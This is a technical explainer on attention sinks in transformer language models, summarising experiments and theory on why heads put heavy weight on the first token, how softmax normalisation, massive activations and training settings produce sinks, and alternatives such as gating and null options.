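Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. Perplexity was 5,158 when the cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it held the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020. The content of those four tokens made little difference, since perplexity was 5.60 when Xiao and colleagues replaced them with four newlines.

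They also varied the number of first tokens kept, using 400,000 tokens of text from books. The total cache size stayed the same within each row.

| Model | None kept | One | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,360 | 11.9 | 10.5 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| MPT-7B | 460 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.6 | 12.0 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.9 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 12.1 |

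Their advice to keep four tokens rests on Llama-2-7B, since a single token is enough in the other three models.

Losing the sink does so much damage because softmax weights must sum to one. If a head gives the sink 90% of its weight, removing the sink from the denominator multiplies every other weight by ten. The ratios between the remaining tokens' weights don't change. But if the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output becomes about ten times as large, and later layers receive inputs unlike any from training.

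A slower method avoids the collapse without keeping any of the original first tokens. It recomputes all keys and values in the window at every step, so the model processes the oldest token in the window as a first token, with nothing before it to attend to. The model therefore needs a token that it has processed as the first, but that token can come from anywhere in the book.

### From a lone token to a massive activation

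The first token attends only to itself, so each head's output there is that token's own value vector. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the residual stream (hidden state) at this position therefore depends only on that token.

Within a few layers, a handful of this hidden state's components become very large. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls a component a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In one hidden state of LLaMA2-7B, covering a whole short sentence, at most four of about 40,000 components qualify. The largest is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. Massive activations appear abruptly in the output of layer 2, always in the same two dimensions, and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

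In LLaMA2-13B, massive activations occur only on the starting token, whatever that token is. The newline test used the same model, so the replacement tokens must have become sinks because of their position. In some other models, massive activations also form on newlines, so the replacement tokens could have become sinks because they were newlines.

Sun and colleagues then changed the massive activations in LLaMA2-13B at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729, while zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did not raise it. Setting the massive activations to their averages over 100 texts left perplexity at 4.88. The model depends on these activations, but they carry almost no information about the particular text.

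### How does a large hidden state become a high logit?

In the models that researchers have measured, each layer normalises the hidden state before computing queries, keys and values. As a result, a large hidden state doesn't produce a long key, which could otherwise give a high logit through its length alone.

In LLaMA2-13B, the first token's hidden state has 5,120 components, including two massive ones of about 1,264 and 781 in size. Normalisation divides the vector by the root mean square of its components, which is about 21 here. The two large components become 61 and 38, while a component of 0.4, the median size, becomes 0.02, so almost nothing remains outside two dimensions. Every head in the layer therefore receives nearly the same input from the first token in every text, and training can point the resulting key in a direction that suits the head's queries.

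The normalisation also includes a trainable scale factor for each dimension, which can shrink the two large components again. Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B the first token's hidden state is far longer than those of other tokens, but its keys and values are much shorter than average. The scale factors probably explain why its keys and values are so short.

A key with a small norm can have a high logit only if its cosine with the query is large. Gu and colleagues confirmed this for the first token, whose key points in a similar direction to the queries of later tokens. *House of Cards* (2024) describes a more general form of this pattern, in which queries tend to have a positive cosine with the keys of tokens that have massive activations and a negative cosine with other keys.

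Suppose a head has dimension 128, and the product of query and key lengths is 100 for ordinary tokens but only 50 for the sink, whose key is half as long. If the cosine between query and key is −0.3 for ordinary tokens and 0.8 for the sink, their logits are −2.7 and 3.5. This gap of 6.2 gives the sink 89% of the weight in a row of 64 tokens. The sink's logit doesn't have to be large, only well above the others. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found slightly positive average logits for the sink tokens and many negative ones elsewhere.

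The short value vector limits what all this weight adds to the output. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues also found that the sink tokens' contribution was nearly identical at every query position, so it acts like a constant that the head adds regardless of the text. (Why a model would want this is the subject of the next section.)

### Random words keep the sink, repeated words remove it

Gu and colleagues measured the sink rate, which is the share of heads whose weight on the first token, averaged over all query positions, exceeds 30%. They used texts of 64 tokens because the rate tends to fall with length. A head with 31% of its weight on the first token counts as much as one with 95%, so the sink rate is not comparable with the average sink masses reported earlier.

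| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |

The type of text had almost no effect on the sink rate. Neither did the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot, except in Mistral, where the rate fell from 97% to 88%. Even Pythia-14M, with 14 million parameters, has sinks.

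The zeros follow from the architecture. LLaMA and Mistral encode position only by rotating queries and keys, not by adding anything to the hidden states. If every token is the same word, all positions start with the same vector and therefore have the same value vector in the first layer. A weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, whatever the weights, so the attention output is the same at every position. The MLP output is then the same at every position too. This repeats in each layer, so the hidden states remain identical across positions through the last layer.

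All the repeated tokens then have massive activations, and none has a distinctive key. Without position encoding, each of the t tokens would get exactly 1/t of the weight. With rotary encoding, the logits can still vary with distance, but they stay bounded, so the weight disperses and no token keeps a fixed share as t grows.

GPT-2 models add a trained vector for each position to the hidden state, so repeated tokens still have different hidden states. Gu and colleagues ran GPT2-XL on repeated tokens and swapped the vectors for positions 1 and 5. The sink rate at the first token fell from 62.3% to 1.4%, and the rate at the fifth token was 57.6%.

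### How do the early layers recognise position zero?

Rotary models have no such vector, so their early layers need another way to identify the first token. Many models begin each text with a beginning-of-sequence token (BOS), whose embedding could serve this purpose. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed the token from Llama-3.1-8B's input, and the sink rate over all layers fell from 93.7% to 89.4%. From the third layer onwards, the rate was almost the same with BOS (95.39%) as without it (95.35%). The embedding therefore matters in the first two layers, and after that the model can form a sink from position alone.

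Peng and colleagues trace the strong attention to the first token to a circuit in the first two layers. At the first position, attention outputs a single unmixed value vector. At later positions it outputs an average of several, which partly cancel, so the result is usually shorter and its direction depends more on the context. The MLPs respond to this difference by adding a large vector in a nearly fixed direction at the first position. After two layers, the hidden state at that position pointed in almost the same direction across 1,024 texts, even without a BOS token.

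A simple model shows how averaging shortens the output. Suppose that all value vectors have length 1 and the same cosine α with some common direction, and are otherwise random. If a head gives them weights pᵢ, the expected squared length of its output is

α² + (1 − α²) Σᵢ pᵢ²

At position zero, the token can attend only to itself, so its weight is 1 and the attention output has length 1. With α = 0.5 and equal weights on 64 tokens, the squared length is 0.26, so the length is about 0.51. In Llama-3.1-8B without a BOS token, the measured length of the first layer's attention output falls from 0.87 at position zero to 0.59 at position 64.

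However, the output's length barely distinguishes the first token from the next. In Llama-3.2-1B, it is 1.04 at position zero and 1.03 at position one, so the MLPs must also use the output's direction. Peng and colleagues plot the states in two dimensions and show that those at position zero already form a cluster inside the first MLP of Llama-3.1-8B, but the cluster appears only when they subtract the output of one attention head.

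Better evidence comes from an intervention by Li and colleagues (2026), which Peng and colleagues summarise. They blocked a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier tokens, and it became a sink. Increasing the variance of the token's attention output had the same effect, but lengthening its hidden-state vector did not. The repeated-word result fits too, since averaging identical vectors cancels nothing out, so every position looks like position zero.

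Mistral-7B (version 0.3) is an exception, because its sink rate falls from 87.5% to 1.9% without BOS. Peng and colleagues attribute this to sliding-window attention during training, in which later tokens can no longer attend to the first one. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gu and colleagues trained small models with window attention, tested them without BOS, and still found a sink on the first token of the text as long as the window was large enough.

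Peng and colleagues also suggest that the hidden state becomes so large because its size keeps its direction stable while the rest of the model changes. If a training step shifts the hidden state sideways by a small vector δ, the normalised state moves by only about δ/r, where r is the root mean square of the hidden state's components.

But a sink can form without this. Force-sink masking reserves 16 of the residual stream's 2,048 dimensions for position zero and leaves the rest for all other tokens, which makes the first token's key distinctive by construction. In a model of about one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the method raised the sink rate from 54% to just over 71%, with much smaller hidden states. Average accuracy on five benchmarks also rose, from 52.3% to 54.6%. The benefit may come from faster early training, because after 100 billion tokens the method no longer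 had a clear advantage over a standard model. A design that multiplies the attention output by a trainable gate also reached 54.6% after 20 billion tokens, with a sink rate of only 0.5%, so the accuracy gain doesn't require a sink.

### When does the sink form during training?

To find out what training contributes, Gu and colleagues trained small LLaMA-style models, with about 60 million parameters excluding embeddings, on 5 billion tokens. In the standard setup, the sink emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000, then grew to a final sink rate of 18.2%. In larger models, the sink also keeps growing long after it emerges. In Peng and colleagues' standard model, trained without BOS, the sink rate rose from 10% after 20 billion tokens to 80% after 100 billion.

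The learning rate matters even when a longer run compensates for smaller steps. In the following runs, the product of learning rate and number of steps is constant:

| Learning rate | Steps | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 10,000 | 23.4% | 3.79 |
| 0.0004 | 20,000 | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| 0.0002 | 40,000 | 16.8% | 3.68 |
| 0.0001 | 80,000 | 6.3% | 3.67 |

The model with the fewest sinks predicts text best, so the sink rate does not simply measure how well a model has learned.

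Weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at each step, has a less regular effect. The sink rate was 15.2% without it, 18.2% at the standard strength of 0.1 and 41.1% at 0.5. At 2.0 it fell to 6.1%, and at 5.0 to practically zero, but by then the loss had risen from 3.72 to 5.24, and the model had barely learned to predict text. The amount of data also mattered. With only 50 or 100 million distinct tokens, the rate stayed below 1%, even early in training before the model began to overfit.

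### Moving the sink to another token

Changes to the training data can move the sink. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones, the sink rate was 14.1% at the second token and 2.0% at the first. When they put the same fixed token in second place in every text, the rate was 69.0% there and zero at the first position. A fixed token in third place had much the same effect. Tokens in these positions can attend to earlier ones, so a token can become a sink even if it can attend to more than itself. When a token is the same in every text, the model can also easily give it a constant key.

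The sink can form on a key that doesn't belong to any token in the text. Gu and colleagues gave each head one extra trainable key with a value vector fixed at zero. The sink rate was 73.3% for this extra key and 0% for the first token, and the loss changed by no more than 0.01. When they instead added an extra value vector without a key, the sink stayed on the first token.

They then replaced the extra key's zero value vector with a fixed non-zero one. When this vector was 20 times its basic length, the extra key's sink rate fell to 1.5% and the first token's rose to 25.9%. The model evidently puts surplus weight on a key whose value vector has little effect on the output, and returns to the first token if the extra key has a large unwanted value.

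Xiao and colleagues had earlier trained 160-million-parameter models with a trainable sink token at the start of every text. Keeping only that token and the recent ones gave a perplexity of 18.0, while the standard model came close only when its first two tokens were kept. An extra token with its key and value fixed at zero worked less well, giving a perplexity of 19.9 with one initial token kept. Its logit is always 0, so a head can give it a large weight only by making the other logits well below zero.

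Trained models also form sinks on tokens other than the first. LLaMA2-7B has one on the first full stop or newline as well as on the starting token, and Mixtral-8x7B also has them on words such as "and" and "of". Sun and colleagues suggest that the model loses little information when it overwrites the content of such tokens. In models that process images, massive activations appear on seemingly random patches, and *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sinks as mostly uninformative background. Causal masking cannot explain why these patches become sinks, because every patch can attend to every other one.

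### What if the weights need not sum to 1?

The softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to 1, even when no token matches the query. Gu and colleagues tested whether this constraint produces the sink by replacing the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each logit into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others. A head can then give every token a weight near zero.

When Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with unnormalised sigmoid attention in small models, the sink rate fell from 18.2% to 0.4% and the massive activations disappeared. The loss was slightly lower, at 3.70 instead of 3.73. They divided the sigmoid weights by their sum only afterwards, to compute a comparable sink rate. When they also divided by the sum during training, the sink returned, with a rate of 30.2%. Both versions use the sigmoid, so the difference between them comes from the normalisation rather than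 from the exponential function in the softmax.

The result held in models of one billion parameters, the largest they trained. The sink rate was 45.1% with softmax and 2.5% with the unnormalised sigmoid. The sigmoid model's loss was slightly higher this time, at 3.10 compared with 3.07 for softmax.

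## What do attention sinks do for the model?

The sigmoid experiments in the previous section showed that sinks nearly disappear when attention weights don't have to sum to 1. The sink is therefore linked to softmax's normalisation, but this doesn't explain what a model gains from putting so much weight on one token. One explanation is that the sink acts as a no-op, a computer instruction that does nothing, by giving a head a harmless place to put its weight when no token is relevant. The over-mixing account is that the sink keeps tokens from absorbing too much of each other's information over many layers. The information account is that the sink holds something useful and passes it to the tokens that attend to it.

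### How a sink turns a head down

Let c be the total weight on all tokens other than the sink, and v₀ the sink's value vector. The head's output is then

output = (1 − c) v₀ + c × (average value vector under the content distribution)

If v₀ is close to zero, only the second term remains, and c works like a volume control. Its setting depends on the sink's logit b and on λ, the log-sum-exp of all the other logits. Dividing the softmax's numerator and denominator by the sum of the other exponentials gives

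c = 1 / (1 + exp(b − λ))

The head is almost off when the sink's logit b is well above λ, and almost fully on when b is well below it. Suppose b is 10 and 1,000 other tokens have logits of 0. Then λ is 6.9 and c is 4%, so the head adds very little. If one of those tokens matches the query and its logit rises to 12, λ rises to 12.0 and c to 88%, and nearly all of that weight is on the matching token.

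On long inputs, dispersion can turn on a head that should stay off, unless the irrelevant tokens' logits are low enough. With 100,000 irrelevant tokens at a logit of 0, λ is 11.5 and c is 82%, even though nothing matches the query.

### A task that softmax attention can't solve without a sink

Ran-Milo (2026) proves in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that some tasks can be solved only with a sink. In the proof's task, every sequence starts with a start token (BOS) that has no content, and all later tokens carry random numbers. One of these later tokens, at a random position, is the trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the mean of the numbers from the first token after BOS through the trigger. At every other position it must output zero.

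The first theorem concerns a model with a single softmax head. If its worst-case error is small enough, then with probability as close to 1 as desired, it puts almost all its weight on BOS at every position except the trigger. The proof works by contradiction:

1. BOS can attend only to itself, and its output must be zero, so its value vector must be close to zero.
2. Suppose that the head gives a content token substantial weight at a position where the output must be zero. In a shorter sequence without its competitors, the token's weight would be at least as high, and the output would still have to be zero. Other tokens therefore can't be cancelling its contribution, and its own value vector must be close to zero.
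3. A token's value vector is the same whichever position attends to it. The token therefore contributes almost nothing at the trigger either, although its content belongs in the mean. Two sequences that differ only in this token get outputs that can differ only by a multiple of the trigger's value vector, which isn't enough to match both correct answers.

BOS is the only token that can take the weight without causing an error, because its content never has to appear in an output.

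Ran-Milo also shows that a head with ReLU attention needs no sink. ReLU sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and the head then divides them by the number of tokens after BOS. The head can score every content token 1 at the trigger and 0 everywhere else, so it outputs the exact mean at the trigger and exactly zero elsewhere. ReLU needs the division because it can't average by itself, but Ran-Milo notes that a similar scaling would not remove softmax's need for a sink. His proof also covers any attention whose weights sum to at least some positive constant, provided that adding a token never raises the weights of the others, so the need for a sink comes from a minimum on the total weight and doesn't require a sum of exactly 1.

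He confirmed both results by training small models on sequences of 16 tokens. Across 1,000 test sequences with the trigger in position 8, the softmax head put nearly all its weight on BOS at every other position, with almost no variation. The ReLU head solved the task about equally well with almost no weight on BOS.

For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a strong sink at one or more of the non-trigger positions, and it doesn't identify the layer. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, one head in the last layer gave BOS almost no weight while others had clear sinks. The models in the proof also have no MLPs and no residual stream, so the theorem doesn't cover a transformer in which an MLP cancels a head's unwanted output. It shows that softmax sometimes forces a sink, but it doesn't explain why most heads in a large language model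 have one.

### Heads that wait for a trigger

Some heads in language models behave as in this task. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and attends to the start token otherwise. In the paper's example, the start token's value vector has the smallest norm and the apostrophe's has the largest, so the head adds a lot when the previous token is an apostrophe and very little otherwise.

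The trigger can also be the type of text. Ran-Milo cites a head in Llama-2-7B that Guo and colleagues called "active-dormant" in 2024. On code, it attends to many different tokens, but on Wikipedia text it puts nearly all its weight on the first token. Both heads are hand-picked examples, so they show that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) claims that all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B need a sink, and that without one a head adds noise to the residual stream and worsens predictions. About 17% of the weight outside the sink goes to function words at least 65 tokens back, and the paper interprets these words as playing a similar role, as anchors that keep the softmax's denominator near its usual size. But this category contains whatever matched none of the paper's twelve named operations, so some of that weight could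 serve purposes not on the list.

The best causal evidence for the no-op account comes from vision transformers, which split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found sinks with very short value vectors in trained models of this kind. Setting such a sink's value vector to zero, or replacing it with the value vector of a sink in another image, hardly changed the final representations of the patches. Giving the sink an ordinary token's value vector, or removing the attention to the sink, changed them far more. This suggests that heads need to be able to attend to these sinks and that the sinks' value vectors need to stay close to zero, but that their exact values hardly matter.

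### Do sinks prevent over-mixing?

Barbero and colleagues accept that sinks let heads do nothing, and propose a reason a model would need so many inactive heads. Attention averages information from different tokens, and repeated averaging makes the tokens more alike. In a transformer without residual connections or non-linear parts, the differences between tokens shrink exponentially with depth, which is called rank collapse. Real transformers have these components, but Barbero and colleagues argue that they still need to limit mixing, especially when they have many layers or long inputs.

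Their argument considers how far a small change in one token's input vector can move another token's final vector. The change can travel by many paths. In each layer it either stays at its position, through the residual stream, or passes to a later token through attention. Barbero and colleagues prove an upper bound of the form

sensitivity ≤ Cᴸ × (sum over all paths of the product of the weights along each path)

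Here L is the number of layers and C limits how much any one layer can amplify a change. Each weight along a path is a sum over all heads, plus a term for the residual stream.

A sink on the first token lowers this bound because that token attends only to itself. A change to a later token cannot reach it, so the attention heads give the first token carries none of that change. If every head gives the first token 80% of its weight, removing the sink multiplies the remaining weights by five. A path that passes between tokens three times then contributes 125 times as much to the bound. The first position would be the best place for the sink because no other token can affect it.

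The bound assumes that the attention weights are fixed, but a change in the input can also shift them. And it is only an upper bound, so a model could be insensitive to such changes for other reasons, without sinks.

To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. The effect spread much more widely without the start token. On addition problems of increasing length, the final token vectors also stayed further from their mean when the start token was present. But removing a token the model has learned to rely on may disrupt much more than mixing, so mixing may not explain the whole difference.

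### Larger models and longer contexts

The bound grows with depth, number of heads and context length, so Barbero and colleagues predicted stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. They checked the first prediction on the three sizes of Llama 3.1, using 170 prompts:

| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads with an average first-token weight above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% |
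| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% |

The last figure is a share of heads, although Barbero and colleagues also describe it as almost 80% of the attention in the 405B model. The average attention to the first token could be as low as 63%, if those heads were all just above 0.8 and the others gave it none, or as high as 96%, if those heads gave it all their attention and the others were just below 0.8.

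The test of the second prediction used models of about 120 million parameters, each trained on 5 billion tokens, with different context lengths. Sinks were almost absent in models trained with a context length of 128 tokens and much more common in those trained with longer contexts, while the models' losses were similar.

Both results fit the over-mixing account, but the no-op account predicts similar results. A model with 16,128 heads probably has more heads with nothing to fetch for a given token than a model with 1,024, and a longer text contains more irrelevant tokens for a head to avoid. Distinguishing the two accounts would require cases in which a head could fetch something relevant but the model predicts better when the head doesn't.

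### Does the sink need a start token?

Barbero and colleagues then tested whether the sink depends on a special start token. Developers usually join training documents end to end and cut the result into pieces of fixed length, here 2,048 tokens. A token can attend to earlier documents in the same piece unless a stricter mask limits it to its own document. The models again had about 120 million parameters, but trained on 30 billion tokens. The sink rate uses the same 30% threshold as the previous section.

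| Attention in training | Start token in training | Start token in test | Sink rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across documents | None | No | 65.2% | 2.70 |
| Across documents | Always first in the piece | Yes | 90.8% | 2.69 |
| Across documents | Always first in the piece | No | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Own document only | None | No | 28.2% | 2.67 |
| Own document only | Before each document | Yes | 83.3% | 2.67 |
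| Own document only | Before each document | No | 50.2% | 2.68 |
| Own document only | Always first in the piece | Yes | 90.6% | 2.67 |
| Own document only | Always first in the piece | No | 0.00% | 7.78 |

A sink forms on the first token even when a model is trained without a start token. But if every training sequence begins with the same start token, the model predicts much worse without it.

The table also counts against a strict version of the over-mixing account. Among the models that attend only within documents, the sink rate ranges from 28% to 91% at the same loss of 2.67. A small model can evidently predict text just as well with far fewer first-token sinks. Such a model might have sinks on other tokens instead, which this measure doesn't detect.

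### Sinks that tag other tokens

In a decoder, a sink later in the text can carry information about the tokens before it, unlike an ordinary start token, which attends only to itself. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that such sinks label groups of tokens, in a process they call "catch, tag, release". The sink first draws attention from the tokens after it. Its value vector then adds the same component, the tag, to each of them. The tag stays in the residual stream, where later layers can use it to pick out the group.

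They show how this could work with a two-layer model that averages the numbers after a separator. Each number x enters as the vector (x, −1), and the separator as (0, −t) for some large t. In the first layer, the logit between two numbers x and y is xy + 1, while the separator's logit for any later number is t. If t is large enough, every number after the separator puts almost all its attention weight on the separator and receives the separator's value vector, (0, t). After this layer, the second component is close to t for these numbers and close to 0 for all other tokens.

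The second layer scores tokens by this second component. The tagged numbers nearly tie for the highest score, so the head weights them almost equally and outputs approximately their mean. For the sequence 0.4, 0.7, separator, 0.2, 0.6, with t = 10 and the simplest choice of the remaining constants, the output is 0.398, while the correct mean is 0.4.

According to the paper, averaging makes this mechanism necessary. But the theorem starts from parameters that implement the mechanism, so it proves only that the mechanism is sufficient. The later conference version, *Attention Sinks*, makes the weaker claim that the mechanism can solve a minimal problem and emerges in training on that problem.

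The evidence from a trained model comes from Phi-3 Medium, an open model from Microsoft. In one head of layer 3, Zhang and colleagues found two sinks, and the head's outputs formed two clusters according to which sink a token attended to. This clustering is almost inevitable, since tokens that put most of their weight on the same sink receive nearly the same vector. A similar grouping was still visible in layer 17, which is more informative, although it doesn't prove that the later layers use the grouping.

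Zhang and colleagues also compared three ways of removing half of the model's parameters. One, OATS, preserves the low-rank structure that the researchers think causes the sinks, while the other two lost some of the sinks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the three compressed models scored about the same without worked examples in the prompt. With up to five examples, the OATS model scored higher than the other two, which would make sense if tags help separate the examples. But the methods change much else in the model, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the sinks.

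The conference version adds that simple classifiers can read meaningful information from the tags, such as whether a statement is true. A classifier can find information that the model never uses, so this too is only indirect evidence that the tags have a function.

### What happens when the start token gets content?

Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, made the start token carry information by letting it attend to the whole prompt in one layer. Its hidden state had been almost the same for every input, but after this change it could be used to identify the right prompt among 500 in up to 68% of cases in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and up to 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, two models that process both images and text.

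The start token then received less attention in later layers. The drop ranged from 2 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B to 52 in Qwen3-VL-8B. This fits the no-op account, which holds that a token with its own content is a worse place to put unused attention weight. However, the change also altered the token's keys, which could have lowered its logits for unrelated reasons.

Later tokens could apparently use the new content. Llama-3.1-8B's average score on four text benchmarks rose from 56.2% to 60.9% with the same style of prompt. As Zhu and colleagues point out, this model had the smallest drop in attention to the start token, so the size of the redistribution alone can't explain the gain.

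### Do the accounts describe different sinks?

The no-op and information accounts make opposite predictions about the value vector. If a head gives a sink a share 1 − ε of its weight and its output has length at most δ, Fesser and colleagues show that the length of the sink's value vector is at most

(δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

where V is the length of the longest value vector. With 95% of the weight on the sink, an output no longer than 0.1 and V = 1, the sink's value vector can't be longer than 0.16. A sink that passes on information needs a longer one. The same sink therefore can't do both for the same head at the same position, but different sinks in one model can.

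Fesser and colleagues found both kinds in DINOv2-Giant, a large vision transformer. One group, mostly in early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. The other, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to all patches, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcasting.

Broadcasting sinks may act as a built-in bias rather than a store of information about the image. Setting their value vectors to zero changed the final representations substantially, but replacing them with a sink's value vector from a different image had a much smaller effect than replacing them with an ordinary token's. Much of what these sinks add must therefore be the same for every image, like the constant contribution that Sun and colleagues found in LLaMA2-7B.

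Evidence from models that combine images and text is also mixed. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) traces their sinks partly to the image encoder and partly to the language model. An encoder has no causal mask, so a patch can gather information from the whole image before the language model receives it. The paper proposes repositioning these patches so that the language model can use them better. A result for such patches doesn't apply to the first token of a text, which can attend only to itself.

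Zhang and colleagues suspect that language models have a similar division, in which the earlier accounts correctly describe the first-token sink and tagging occurs at later sinks that depend on the text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, by Wong, Zhang and colleagues, likewise reports a class of sinks that differ fundamentally from the start token's sink. Previously known sinks on other tokens had resembled the start token's, emerging in the same layer and persisting through the network.

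The disagreement is also partly about definitions. Su and colleagues count a token as a sink only if it receives far more attention than its limited information would justify, which excludes most information-carrying sinks by definition. Fesser and colleagues define sinks by attention weight alone and don't specify their function. Ruscio et al. (2025), in *What Are You Sinking?*, view sinks as reference points that give the model a stable coordinate system. A reference point could have a short or long value vector, so this view could be compatible with either of the other accounts.

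### Adding a null option to the softmax

If sinks exist because a head can't otherwise do nothing, then giving it another way should remove them. The simplest design adds 1 to the softmax's denominator:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (1 + Σₘ exp(sₘ))

Adding 1 to the softmax denominator makes the weights sum to less than 1, and to almost 0 when all logits are very low. This is the same as adding an invisible token with a logit of 0 and a value vector of zero. Xiao and colleagues tested this as a zero sink token, which worked less well than a trainable one.

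If the null option's logit is fixed at 0, a head must lower the other logits to about −9.9 to put 95% of the weight on the null option in a row of 1,000 tokens. If that logit is a trainable parameter b, the denominator becomes exp(b) + Σₘ exp(sₘ), and training can raise b instead of lowering the other logits. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models learn one such logit for each head.

Gu and colleagues ran the closest test with published sink rates. They added a key with a zero value vector, and the sink moved from the first token to that key with almost no change in loss. The key's logit depends on the query, so it is more flexible than one constant per head. In that model, then, the first token served only as a null option, and any other null option would work as well. The test doesn't show that the model predicts better without a first-token sink.

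Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, show in theory how a null option could improve predictions. In their model, one token in each sequence carries a hidden signal and the rest contain only noise. Several heads are trained to retrieve the signal token, and the model averages their outputs. No token can serve as a sink, so a head that doesn't match the signal must still distribute its full weight, which adds noise to the average. Scaling that head down permanently helps only partly, because it might match the signal in another sequence. A trainable term in the denominator lets each head switch off for some inputs and not others. Sagitova and colleagues prove that ordinary softmax is generally not optimal for this task, and they derive an optimal version in which all heads share one denominator, so a head with weak matches contributes less.

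### Gating the output

Qiu and colleagues (2025) instead multiply the head's ordinary weighted average by a trainable gate between 0 and 1. The gate depends on the token at the query position, so the head can output almost nothing regardless of which tokens it attends to. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses this design. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that such a gate removes the need for a sink.

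Peng and colleagues confirmed this in billion-parameter models, where the gate almost eliminated the sink and benchmark accuracy rose by about two percentage points. The gated softmax weights still sum to 1, so normalisation produces a sink only when the head has no other way to reduce its output. But a closed gate also stops the head from mixing information between tokens, so the result fits the no-op and over-mixing accounts equally well.

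In image models, gating affects the two kinds of sink differently. Fesser and colleagues trained four versions of a vision transformer for 50 epochs. Besides the gate, they tested a global pathway, which adds the same weighted average of all patches to every patch without using an attention head. A training penalty discouraged the attention heads from broadcasting a shared vector themselves. The last two columns of the table give accuracy on ImageNet, a classification benchmark, and a score from 0 to 1 for outlining objects in Pascal VOC images.

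| Version | No-op sinks per image | Broadcasting sinks per image | ImageNet | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% | 0.601 |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% | 0.595 |
| Global pathway with penalty | not reported | 0.04 | 54.9% | 0.527 |
| Both | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% | 0.610 |

The gate eliminated the no-op sinks, as expected if they were a substitute for an off switch. But it increased the number of broadcasting sinks about fortyfold, so those must serve another purpose. Adding the global pathway to the gated model removed 86% of the broadcasting sinks, which suggests that their purpose is to give all patches a common component.

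Fewer sinks did not mean better representations. The version with the fewest broadcasting sinks scored worst on both benchmarks, and the version with the best Pascal VOC score had about six times as many as the standard model. Replacing the sinks in deeper layers of a DINOv2 model with dedicated extra tokens, called registers, doesn't remove the underlying computation. Fesser and colleagues found that the registers took over most of the sink weight and split into the same two groups, most with short value vectors and a smaller number that broadcast.

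## When does a head act as a lookup, and when as an average?

A head performs a near-hard lookup when its output is close to a single token's value vector. Giving 90% of its weight to one token doesn't guarantee this, because the output also depends on the other tokens' value vectors.

### A test that includes the values

Let w be the highest weight in a row and v the value vector of the token that has it. Let u be the weighted average of all the other value vectors, with their weights rescaled to sum to 1. The head's output is then

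output = w v + (1 − w) u

Subtracting v from both sides gives

output − v = (1 − w)(u − v)

Since u is an average of the other value vectors, it can't be further from v than the most distant of them. If D is the largest distance between any two value vectors in the row, then

|output − v| ≤ (1 − w) D

*Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (Hayakawa and Sato, 2024) starts from the same decomposition in a proof about nested brackets.

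Suppose that each value is a single number. The top token has a weight of 90% and a value of 1, and all the other tokens have a value of −9. The output is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0, because the other tokens cancel the top token's contribution. D is 10 here, and the error of 1 is the largest that the bound allows. If the other values were 0.8, the output would be 0.98, and the same attention row would be a good lookup.

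The bound also shows how sharp a head has to be to keep the error within a given limit. If D is 10 and later layers can tolerate an error of 0.1, the top token needs 99% of the weight. In a row of 1,000 tokens, if all the other logits are equal, the top logit has to exceed them by 11.5.

A head with flat weights can also act as a lookup. If ten tokens each have a weight of 10% and the same value vector, the output is exactly that vector, so the head has retrieved a single value from ten tokens.

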